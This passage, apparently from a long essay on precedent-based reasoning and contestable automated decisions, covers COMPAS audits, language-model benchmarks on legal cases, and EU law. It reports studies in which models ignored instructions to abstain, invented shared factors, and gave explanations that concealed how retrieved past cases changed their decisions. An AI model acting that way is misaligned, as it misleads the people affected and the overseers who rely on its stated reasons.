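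The COMPAS supervision levels appeared to contradict this theorem. Van Woerkom found that 81 per cent were consistent when compared with the three raw risk scores, and 100 per cent when compared with the scores from 1 to 10, which are binned versions of the raw ones.

The theorem assumes that everyone's scores go through the same conversion, but these scores did not. One person's raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending became a 7, while another's lower raw score of 0.11 became an 8. No single norm group could produce both results, so the program must have compared these two people with different groups. Equivant does not publish its norm groups.

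Van Woerkom approximately reconstructed the norm groups. He drew a link between any two people whose conversions could not have come from the same group, and used a standard algorithm to sort everyone into as few groups as it could while keeping linked people apart. It found three groups for general reoffending, three for failure to appear, and one for violent reoffending. Although the algorithm had no information about sex, some of the groups were more than 99.5 per cent male, so the program had probably used separate norms for men. The exact membership is uncertain because some people would fit in more than one group.

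His reconstructed boundaries imply that the same raw score could lead to different labels. This is what would happen to a raw score of 0.15 for general reoffending:

| Reconstructed norm group | People in it | Score from 1 to 10 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5,230 | 9 | High |
| Almost all men | 4,440 | 7 | Medium |
| Almost all men | 2,840 | 8 | High |

There may be a good reason to compare men with other men. But a defendant labeled high-risk would want to know that someone with the same raw score was labeled medium-risk, and that the difference came from a comparison group nobody had told her about. Many studies of COMPAS, including ProPublica's, compared the converted scores as if they were all on the same scale.

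An auditor who had seen only the converted scores would have found the supervision levels perfectly consistent. The contradiction was visible because the raw scores were also available. Judging by a New York manual that van Woerkom cites, the program calculates the supervision level from the converted scores by a fixed rule, and that rule may well have worked as its designers intended. The unequal treatment happened one step earlier, when the raw scores were converted.

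### When a feature points both ways

All these comparisons depend on knowing whether each feature counts for or against an outcome, and sometimes that depends on the other features of the case. In the fictional hospital-visiting benefit from the neural-network experiments, living far from the hospital harms the claim of someone visiting an in-patient but helps the claim of someone visiting an out-patient.

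Van Woerkom audited 99,988 decisions that followed the rules of this benefit without error. Only 71.1 or 48.5 per cent were consistent, depending on how he determined the directions. One method used each feature's separate correlation with the outcome, and the other used logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together. The two methods disagreed only about distance, for which both estimates were almost zero, so its direction was close to random.

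The problem was worse when he kept only age, sex, distance and type of patient. A single correct refusal then contradicted every correct approval, so all those approvals counted as inconsistent. When he instead removed sex, distance and type of patient, and set one pension age for everyone, all the decisions were consistent. A single feature can cause the same problem. Prakken and Ratsma give the example of blood pressure, where a high or low reading may indicate illness but a normal one does not.

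An auditor who knew the rules of the benefit could replace distance and type of patient with a single feature, whether the applicant meets the distance requirement. This would remove the contradictions, but the auditor would have applied part of the rule before the audit began.

Even when a feature does point one way, a statistical method can get the direction wrong. On the telephone data, 59 per cent of the records were consistent when van Woerkom used separate correlations and 96 per cent when he used logistic regression. Separate correlations are especially unreliable for rare categories, because their correlations are always close to zero. In the COMPAS data, ranking racial groups this way placed white defendants as the least likely to reoffend and Asian defendants a little over halfway up the order. Yet 28 per cent of the Asian defendants had reoffended, the lowest rate of any group,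 compared with 40 per cent of the white defendants. Van Woerkom left race out of his main analysis, but the example shows how easily an audit could adopt a false assumption about a group and then measure everyone's treatment against it.

### Consistently wrong

Van Woerkom suggests that the a fortiori principle could serve as a concrete definition of fairness for automated decisions, although he says this needs more research. The principle captures something people care about, since most would be angry to learn that an office had refused them and approved somebody with a weaker claim in every respect.

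As a definition of fairness, however, it is too permissive. A system that refuses everyone is consistent, and so is one that ignores a legal requirement, because dropping a feature from an otherwise consistent rule cannot create a conflict. A generalized linear model passes even if it subtracts points for being a woman or for living in a poor district, since the audit takes the direction of each feature as given and doesn't check whether using that feature is legal. The definition is also too strict in some cases, as the error-free welfare decisions show.

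A contradiction between two decisions is therefore a reason to investigate, and can be a strong one if the record contains every input and nobody disputes the directions. The absence of contradictions is very weak evidence that the decisions are right. If the grant agency's software treats every deposit as income, it will refuse both the applicant and her neighbour, and an audit based on total deposits will find the two decisions consistent. The applicant then can't point to a neighbour who was treated better, so she has to argue directly that a loan is not income.

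## What do language models do with precedents?

HYPO, the result model and audits like van Woerkom's can use a case only after someone has turned it into factors or features. A language model can read a judgment or a personal letter directly. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) writes that hand-coded models of legal argument, the kind he helped to invent, are now "passé". He still sees a use for their templates for citing and distinguishing cases, which can guide a language model. With careful prompting, the model can also identify the factors in a case and how strong each one is.

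### Finding factors in text

SMILE lost most of IBP's accuracy at the step of finding factors. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When a model processes a passage, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. They trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, to tell from these numbers alone whether a passage contained a given factor. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the activations must already contain the information.

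For every factor in every model, the probe at the best layer scored at least 0.998 on new passages. A score of 1 means that the probe ranked every passage with the factor above every passage without it, and 0.5 is chance. But a much cruder classifier, which used only words and pairs of adjacent words, also scored close to 1. The test therefore can't show whether the models represented the legal idea or just the vocabulary that goes with it.

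The passages probably made the task too easy. Another language model wrote them, each was two to four sentences long, and almost every one was about a single factor. In a typical passage, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which matches factor F19, no security measures. Zhang and Ashley propose a harder test that changes the legal facts but keeps the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

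They also looked for single internal features that would reveal each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best guide to both F16 (someone could reverse-engineer the product) and F25 (the defendant did reverse-engineer it). A court would treat these facts differently, since only the second shows how the defendant got the information.

Real judgments are longer, contain several factors and describe facts that the parties dispute. Language models already handle some parts of them well. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model extracted the outcomes of child-custody appeals about as accurately as human annotators, who often lost track of the people involved and of references to earlier decisions.

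A court's reasons are harder for a language model to find. For *AnnoCaseLaw*, Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues (2025) had three final-year law students mark up 471 US negligence judgments, and in a 2026 revision they tested how well newer models could reproduce the marks. One category, the application of law to facts, includes only the reasoning needed to explain the decision, so it is close to the stated reason that the reason model depends on. The scores below combine how much of the students' marking a model found with how much of what the model selected the students had also marked. A perfect match would score 100.

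| What the model had to find | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 | Selecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 79 | 71 | 75 | 30 |
| Outcome | 77 | 73 | 80 | 4 |
| Relevant precedents | 63 | 62 | 61 | 48 |
| Application of law to facts | 54 | 55 | 51 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a quarter of the reasoning that the students had marked. If a language model misses half of the court's reason, the reason model will treat the precedent as broader than it is. In identifying relevant precedents, even the best model scored only 15 points higher than a method that selected every case the court cited.

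Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings. Only one student marked each judgment, so nobody knows how closely two students would have agreed. The test also doesn't measure whether a model that finds the right sentence can decide which factor it supports. The old bottleneck has become much cheaper to work through. Processing all 471 judgments cost about $1 with Gemma 4 and $84 with Claude Opus 5, though anyone relying on the results still has to check them.

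### Which differences matter?

Suppose the factors are correct. A lawyer then has to work out which differences between two cases would justify a different outcome. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this on invented pairs of trade-secret cases, with four of CATO's factors in each case. They set three tasks:

1. List every difference that weakens the precedent as an analogy.
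2. Take one such difference and use a hierarchy like CATO's to decide whether one side could play it up and whether the other could play it down.
3. List all the significant differences, meaning those that one side can play up and the other can't play down.

In their worked example, the plaintiff in the precedent took no security measures and lost. The plaintiff in the new case also took none, but the new defendant knew that the information was confidential. The new plaintiff can emphasize this difference because nothing in the precedent suggested that the earlier defendant had notice of confidentiality. For the same reason, the new defendant cannot downplay it, so the difference is significant. The new plaintiff had also waived confidentiality, but she cannot use this to distinguish the precedent because it makes her case weaker than the one the earlier plaintiff lost.

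Each model attempted 253 examples of each task.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30% | 0% |

An answer to the third task counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right differences. This strict standard probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5's fall from 92 to 23 per cent. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences, and a model that judged each one correctly 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would still get all eight right about half the time.

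Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that written reasoning helps a great deal, but more of it did not always help. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens, or word fragments, when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models get lost in unproductive reasoning. Alternatively, hard examples may both take longer and cause more mistakes, in which case the extra length does no harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro also doesn't fit the pattern, since it used slightly more tokens on its correct answers in both the second and third tasks. Shorter reasoning can also fail. In one example, gpt-oss-120b reasoned more concisely than Qwen3 but overlooked a link in the hierarchy, so it wrongly called a difference significant.

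These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But an office may not need a language model for this job, since Zhang and colleagues computed the correct answers with an ordinary program that applies their definitions. A language model could propose the factors, a person could check them, and such a program could compare the cases without mistakes.

It would still be only as good as its definitions. Under the definition above, the lack of a nondisclosure promise stops being significant as soon as the plaintiff shows security measures, even though the defendant can still reasonably reply that locks create no duty of confidence.

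### Arguing from nothing

HYPO prints "None" when it has no argument to make. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They gave eight models a new trade-secret case and two precedents, each described as a list of factors, and asked for a three-step argument like HYPO's. Another model, GPT-4.1, then listed the factors each argument attributed to each case.

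When the cases supported arguments for both sides, the models made few factual mistakes. For every hundred factors in the cases, they added fewer than ten false ones, for example by attributing a factor from one case to another. They left out far more, mentioning between 42 and 85 per cent of the available factors. Some of these omissions may be good advocacy, since a lawyer doesn't mention everything in the file.

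In the hardest test, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the models had instructions to say so and stop. Three of the eight models never did. GPT-4o did best, stopping in 26 of 30 attempts. Another model, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model, wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, but then claimed that they shared two factors.

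GPT-4o did much worse in a similar experiment later that spring. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) gave it 90 sets of cases with nothing in common, and it never refused to argue, even when the prompt stressed that it should. The two experiments used cases of different sizes and different wording for a refusal, which probably explains the gap between 87 per cent and zero. GPT-4o also added about 12 false factors per hundred real ones when the cases had nothing in common, compared with fewer than one when it had a genuine argument to make.

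Zhang and Ashley then added reviewers, which were more instances of the same model that checked each draft against the lists of factors and could end the argument. This worked well when the precedents had been decided for the opposing side. The four models had almost never refused to argue from such precedents, but with reviewers they refused 73 to 92 per cent of the time. When the cases had no factors in common, the refusal rate with reviewers ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o to 88 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. An ordinary program could make both checks perfectly, because it would only need to compare two lists and look up who won.

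These percentages are mostly of historical interest, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier. A newer problem is that a model can describe a precedent accurately without having relied on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns that a model's legal citations are not enough to show that its reasoning is faithful. A more direct test is to change the precedent and see whether the decision changes, as Posner and Saran did with GPT-4o.

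### Ten minutes of hot water

Companies that use a language model to decide refunds or insurance claims can have it look up similar past requests before it answers. Each past request includes its facts and the recorded outcome. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one of these at a time to see which affected the decision.

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each of these borderline requests, they wrote three near-copies with facts that called for denial and three with facts that called for approval.

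In one request, a guest has rented an apartment for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. She reports it on the first day with a video. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. In the three weaker near-copies, the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the guests have used up the hot water by leaving a tap running, or the complaint arrives three weeks after checkout without evidence. In the stronger ones, the host cancels the day before, there is no hot water for the whole stay in winter, or there is no running water at all. DeepSeek decided the request six times in each condition:

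| Past cases shown | Outcome on record | Approvals out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Three weaker requests | Denied | 0 |
| Three weaker requests | Approved | 6 |
| Three weaker requests | Not shown | 6 |
| Three stronger requests | Not shown | 0 |

The model's explanations changed with its decisions. When the other requests were shown without outcomes, it described the hot water problem as an amenity that did not function if those requests were weaker, and as a minor inconvenience if they were stronger. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a reader could not tell from either one that the other requests had changed the decision.

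### What the result model would require

Across all 65 requests, changing the three recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. This increase alone doesn't show that DeepSeek follows precedent, because the result model has more specific requirements. Under that model, if the company refunded a guest whose own running tap had used up the hot water, it must also refund a guest who did nothing wrong. But a refund for a guest with no water at all doesn't determine the decision for a guest who had ten minutes of it. The table compares these requirements with DeepSeek's decisions.

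| Past cases shown | Outcome on record | What the result model requires | DeepSeek's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing | 52% |
| Weaker requests | Approved | Approval | 77% |
| Weaker requests | Denied | Nothing | 32% |
| Stronger requests | Approved | Nothing | 40% |
| Stronger requests | Denied | Denial | 6% |

Where the past cases forced an outcome, DeepSeek's decisions shifted toward it, though it still denied almost a quarter of the requests it should have approved. The other two rows are stranger, because approvals fell in both even though the result model leaves the decision open. They fell even when all three past requests had succeeded. A lawyer could fairly distinguish those successful requests because their facts were stronger, but that only removes a reason to approve the new request and doesn't supply a reason to deny it.

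The comparison is approximate because the stronger near-copies often depended on a different part of the policy. It is hard, for example, to rank a cancelled booking against a small water tank. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of near-copies that changed only the point in dispute. With these, the recorded outcomes had an even larger effect on DeepSeek, at 52 points.

Warnings only partly reduced the effect of past outcomes. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced the effect from 39 to 22 points, and telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced it to 29. When the past cases were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Like a court, DeepSeek gave past outcomes much more weight when the cases closely matched.

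### Larger models and cases without outcomes

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three Claude and three GPT models. The first two columns of figures show how much approvals rose, in percentage points, when the recorded outcomes changed from denied to approved. The last two show the change when stronger past cases replaced weaker ones, with no outcomes shown. Figures in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

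| Model | Outcomes, first set | Outcomes, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
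| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded outcomes, and with the second set Sol's decisions shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Opposite reactions to different requests can also average out to near zero. With the second set, for example, approved outcomes made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

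Opus and Sol failed to treat past decisions as binding by the standard of the result model. There is a good case for what they did, since the instructions told every model to apply the written criteria, and an official who comes across a mistaken refund shouldn't necessarily repeat it. Also, no one argued from the past cases, which appeared only as the output of a lookup tool. The experiment does not show how Opus would respond to a customer who pointed out that a weaker request had succeeded.

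The effect of the facts is harder to defend. Without an outcome, a past case isn't a precedent and has no force under the result model. Yet the approval rates of all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower when the models were given stronger cases instead of weaker ones. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, and the results fit both. The model may infer from the stronger cases what the new request lacks, or those cases may raise its threshold for approval.

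This influence can make a good model worse. Three annotators who had not helped write the requests judged 40 of them from the policy alone. Without any past cases, Sol agreed with their consensus in 95 per cent of its decisions. When a keyword search supplied similar cases with the correct outcomes, agreement fell by 15 percentage points for Sol and 20 for Opus. Opus's agreement was 12 points higher when every outcome was wrong than when every outcome was correct, which is hard to explain if the model was using the cases as precedents. The consensus is an imperfect standard, because the annotators thought the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests.

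With the keyword search, DeepSeek had the more familiar problem of following wrong precedents. When Yao and colleagues reversed every outcome in the collection, the model's decisions moved 25 points towards the wrong outcomes. They still moved 16 points when the collection contained no near-copies of the request. In an office that used such a model, a few careless decisions could therefore lead to more wrong ones.

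The effects may well be smaller in practice. Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek's answers varied and wrote near-copies of them, and a real archive would seldom contain three such close matches. But refused applicants who appeal often have borderline cases too. If the grant agency's software looked up three people with no deposits, the applicant's loan might look like a good reason to refuse her, even though those three cases don't show how loans should be treated.

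### Past cases or written rules?

Past cases can also improve decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared past cases with written rules in five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. The other two were groups of people with different experiences of online abuse, where the task was to rate how toxic a post was from 1 to 5.

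In one condition, the decision-maker read the community's rules or the rating guidelines. In the other, a program found the 15 past cases with the most similar text, the decision-maker marked which applied, and the outcomes of the marked cases determined the decision. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's real decisions or average ratings more often than the rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community that judges personal conflicts, neither improvement was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of doubtful posts may explain this.

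In the four successful groups, people benefited only because the cases they marked were binding. Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own decision after reading the past cases, and these free decisions were no more accurate than decisions based on the rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, only the free decisions beat the rules.

The samples were small. In the coronavirus community, the result for people comes from a single batch of ten comments. The accuracy measure also favours methods that use past cases, because the same moderators or the same kind of raters produced both the precedents and the answers that counted as correct. Past decisions reflect a group's unwritten habits, including bad ones, so a method that copies them will score well even if the habits are unfair.

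The language model has a narrower task in this method than in the refund experiments. GPT-4 Turbo looked at one past case at a time and decided only whether it applied, and a fixed procedure did the rest. This probably limits the harm that a misleading set of cases can do, although the model could still wrongly accept or reject any one of them. Chen and Zhang point out that the process also records exactly which past cases supported a decision. Someone who disagrees with the decision can go through those cases one by one.

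## What would a person need to contest an AI decision?

A person can examine the past cases behind a decision only if the office that made it has to disclose them, and examining them helps her only if someone has the power to change the result. European Union law contains some of the best-known rights to this kind of disclosure and review.

### What European law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where legislation authorises the decision,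 that legislation sets the safeguards. Many welfare decisions would fall under this exception, so a European version of the grant applicant might have to look for her right to contest in national law. The GDPR's preamble lists a right to challenge the decision among the safeguards for every case, but the preamble is not binding in itself.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what information a person needs to use these rights. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's software rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

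An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK should receive her own data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. With the list, CK could have looked for people like herself who had scored better.

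The Court of Justice required less. It held that CK has a right to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not have a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

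Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the systems that the act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The decision does not have to be fully automated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official online text, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to have the decision changed. A program that only compares deposits with a limit might not count as AI under the act.

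Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. It did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. Another provision exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

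None of these provisions gives a person a right to see how an organisation decided similar cases. CK's best hope is that a regulator or court will examine other people's scores and let her see some of them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, calls for guidelines linking Article 86 to the right to complain to a regulator. Its recommendations do not include access to comparable decisions.

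### Can an explanation show that a decision is wrong?

Computer scientists call the kind of explanation the Court suggested a *counterfactual explanation*. One for the grant applicant might be that she would have qualified if her deposits had been R76 lower. Such explanations are useful for *recourse*, which means getting a better decision next time by changing one's circumstances. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that they give people little ground for overturning the decision they already have.

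Suppose a bank's software rejects one person but would accept another who is almost identical. The rejected person can't prove that the rejection was wrong just by pointing to the other person. If the two deserve the same decision, the software is wrong about at least one of them, but the mistake may be accepting the other person. The two may also deserve different decisions. If a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old are alike in every other way, a bank still has a good reason to lend only to the adult.

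Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case, to show which way each feature pushes the result. It might show that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chance of approval, which looks backwards. But this proves only that some of the model's probabilities near her case are inaccurate, possibly not by enough to change any decision. Anchors finds a set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases. If those facts should lead to the opposite decision, the model has decided at least one similar case wrongly, though not necessarily hers.

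They then describe three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is disagreement between equally accurate models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would approve a loan and 70 would reject it. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of deciding wrongly.

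This is a good reason for a human to review the case, but it is weaker evidence against the rejection than it seems. The 30 per cent figure describes the bank's procedure before it picked a model. The disagreement between models alone doesn't show whether the chosen model was right to reject the applicant.

Another kind of evidence is a mistake in the person's data. If correcting it would change the model's output, the bank can't defend the old decision without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their own data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. The last kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as earlier drafts showing that a student accused of cheating wrote her own essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has additional facts. This supports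 the South African court's order that the grant agency accept new evidence on appeal.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard. A person needs only enough evidence to trigger a review, rather than enough to overturn the decision, and a counterfactual can be enough. In one example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had been white. He should be able to demand a review even if a smaller change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have got him the job.

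But a company may tell Kenji only about the experience. Every decision has many true counterfactuals, and the company has an interest in choosing a harmless one. Checking them all takes a lot of computation because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were.

Some errors also lie outside the model. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it judges her debts too high for her income. The bank may have copied a number wrongly, used an old record or calculated her debt-to-income ratio with the wrong formula. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the ratio, because Aisha could then see that hers was already low enough. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her its record and ask whether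 it was correct.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of questions of their own, with help from case workers who know the law and the system. Kenji could then ask directly about his race. The limit is partly meant to protect privacy, because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers.

These proposals work best when a model predicts a fact, such as whether a borrower will repay. The grant applicant disputes what "income" means, and more accurate prediction cannot settle that. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude challenges to an organisation's own standards. The applicant needs a way to make a legal argument and have it affect the result.

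### Systems that can be argued with

*Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (Francesco Leofante and colleagues, 2024) argues that a contestable system has to assess people's objections and revise its decision-making when an objection succeeds. Formal argumentation suits this because it represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack each other. A person can add an argument or dispute an existing one, and the program then recalculates the outcome.

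Gabriel Freedman and colleagues built a system of this kind for checking factual claims, which they call an argumentative language model. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a starting strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines them. In one common version, a claim has a starting strength b, its supporting arguments have a combined strength S, and its attacking arguments have a combined strength A. The final strength is

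b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A, and b − b(A − S) otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that the agency should refuse the grant, with a starting strength of 0.5. The deposit above the limit supports the claim with a strength of 0.8. The objection that the money was a loan attacks the claim, but has a strength of 0.2 without evidence. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The applicant then submits her cousin's letter, which supports the objection with a strength of 0.9. The objection rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.44. If the agency refuses an application only when the claim's strength is above 0.5, she gets the grant.

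Freedman and colleagues tested their system on sets of true and false claims and found it about as accurate as other ways of using the same language models. They also proved that objections move the result in the right direction. For example, strengthening an argument against a claim can't make the claim stronger. This is an advantage over a language model that might not respond to an objection. But they did not test whether people could use the system to correct real decisions, and someone still has to justify the numbers. If the agency had given the letter a strength of 0.5, the objection would have reached only 0.6 and the applicant would have lost.

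Freiesleben and colleagues make a related criticism of Algocate, an earlier tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. Algocate needs a complete logical statement of the organisation's norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength, which they consider hard to provide in practice. The formal models of precedent could supply part of that ranking without numbers, but only for reasons that a tribunal has already compared.

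### One refusal, five challenges

Suppose the grant applicant can appeal to a tribunal whose rulings bind the agency, and the tribunal has decided two cases. In *Loan*, the man with no earnings went over the income limit but won because he had to repay the money. In *Support*, a woman with no earnings went over the limit because her brother sent her money every month. She did not have to repay him, and she lost because the support was regular.

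According to the agency's file, the applicant has no earnings, her deposits exceed the limit, and a relative sends her money every month. The file does not mention a duty to repay. On these facts, *Support* requires the agency to refuse her.

She can start by disputing the description of her case. Her cousin's letter shows that she has to repay the money, and her bank statements show two payments, which she says are not regular support. If the agency accepts the letter but not her point about the payments, neither precedent settles her case. If it accepts both, her case has the same factors as *Loan*, and the agency must pay her. She needs a reviewer who can do more than run the software again on the old file.

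If the agency insists that the payments are regular, she can still distinguish *Support*, because the woman in that case did not have to repay her brother. The tribunal is then free to decide either way, so to get the grant, she also has to persuade it that a duty to repay outweighs regular support.

She might also cite *Loan*, an earlier case that went the other way. It helps her, but the tribunal could still rule against her while the finding of regular support stands. She can also point to her neighbour's grant. It is not a binding precedent, but if the neighbour's file contains the same factors as hers, the agency ought to explain the difference or admit that one of the decisions is wrong. She knows about the grant only because they are neighbours. Most applicants would need the agency to search its records for similar cases.

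An earlier case may also have been wrong. Suppose the tribunal in *Support* overlooked a binding court ruling that income means regular pay from work, business or investments. The applicant can ask a higher court to overrule *Support*, or ask the tribunal to disregard it if the law allows. The agency may likewise reply that it paid her neighbour by mistake. It should then have to record the mistake and stop approving similar applications. Otherwise, whenever an applicant found a favourable decision, the agency could call it a mistake and keep making others like it.

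Finally, she can argue that regular help from relatives should never count against anyone. This challenge can succeed even if the agency has described her case correctly and applied every precedent faithfully. But it is the hardest to make in an individual appeal, because the official who hears it usually has no power to change the rules. The two South African campaign groups had to go to the High Court to get the definition of income changed.

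The table sets out what each challenge would require.

| Challenge | What the operator must record | What it must disclose | Who must have power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor is wrong or missing | The evidence for each factor, who or what assigned it, and which facts nobody checked | The person's whole file, in time for an appeal | A reviewer who can accept new evidence and correct the file |
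| The cited case differs | The factors and stated reason in the cited case | The ruling, and how the operator matched it to the new case | A reviewer who can weigh a new combination of factors |
| An earlier case went the other way | The factors, outcome and date of every decision, and the version of the software | The closest cases on both sides, without names | A reviewer who can apply binding precedents and make the operator justify or correct inconsistent decisions |
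| The earlier case was wrong | Whether anyone has overruled or withdrawn it, and which later decisions relied on it | Its current status and the reasons for any change | A court or tribunal that can overrule it or disregard it |
| The factor should not count | The factor's legal basis, which side it favours, and how often it changes the outcome | A public list of factors, and the result in the person's case without the disputed one | A court or rule-maker that can remove the factor for everyone |

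European law comes closest to meeting the requirements in the first row, because the GDPR lets people see and correct their own data. It provides much less for the third row. For the remaining rows, people depend mostly on ordinary appeals and court cases, where they may have the right to make the argument but lack the records to support it.

### The Dutch police

The Dutch police have used tools based on formal argumentation and past cases. Daphne Odekerken and Floris Bex described one in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop Classification of Fraudulent Web Shops* (2020). Rules turn observations about an online shop into factors, and the program compares these with the factors of shops that analysts have already classified. It shows the analyst how it reached its suggestion and which factors, if corrected, might change that suggestion. The analyst can also add a new factor when fraudsters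 change their methods.

Another tool helps people who report paying for goods online and receiving nothing. It asks questions to work out whether the facts suggest fraud, and it can stop once no further answer could change its conclusion.

Odekerken, Bex and Henry Prakken later applied this idea to the result model in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*. They call a case *stable* if the precedents have the same effect on it whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. If a case isn't stable, their method finds which possibilities an investigator would have to rule out to make it stable.

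In the grant case, suppose the agency knows that the applicant has no earnings and that her deposits exceed the limit, but doesn't know whether she has to repay the money or whether it arrives every month.

| Must she repay the money? | Does it arrive every month? | What the two precedents require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agency must pay, because of *Loan* |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | The agency must refuse, because of *Support* |
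| No | No | Nothing |

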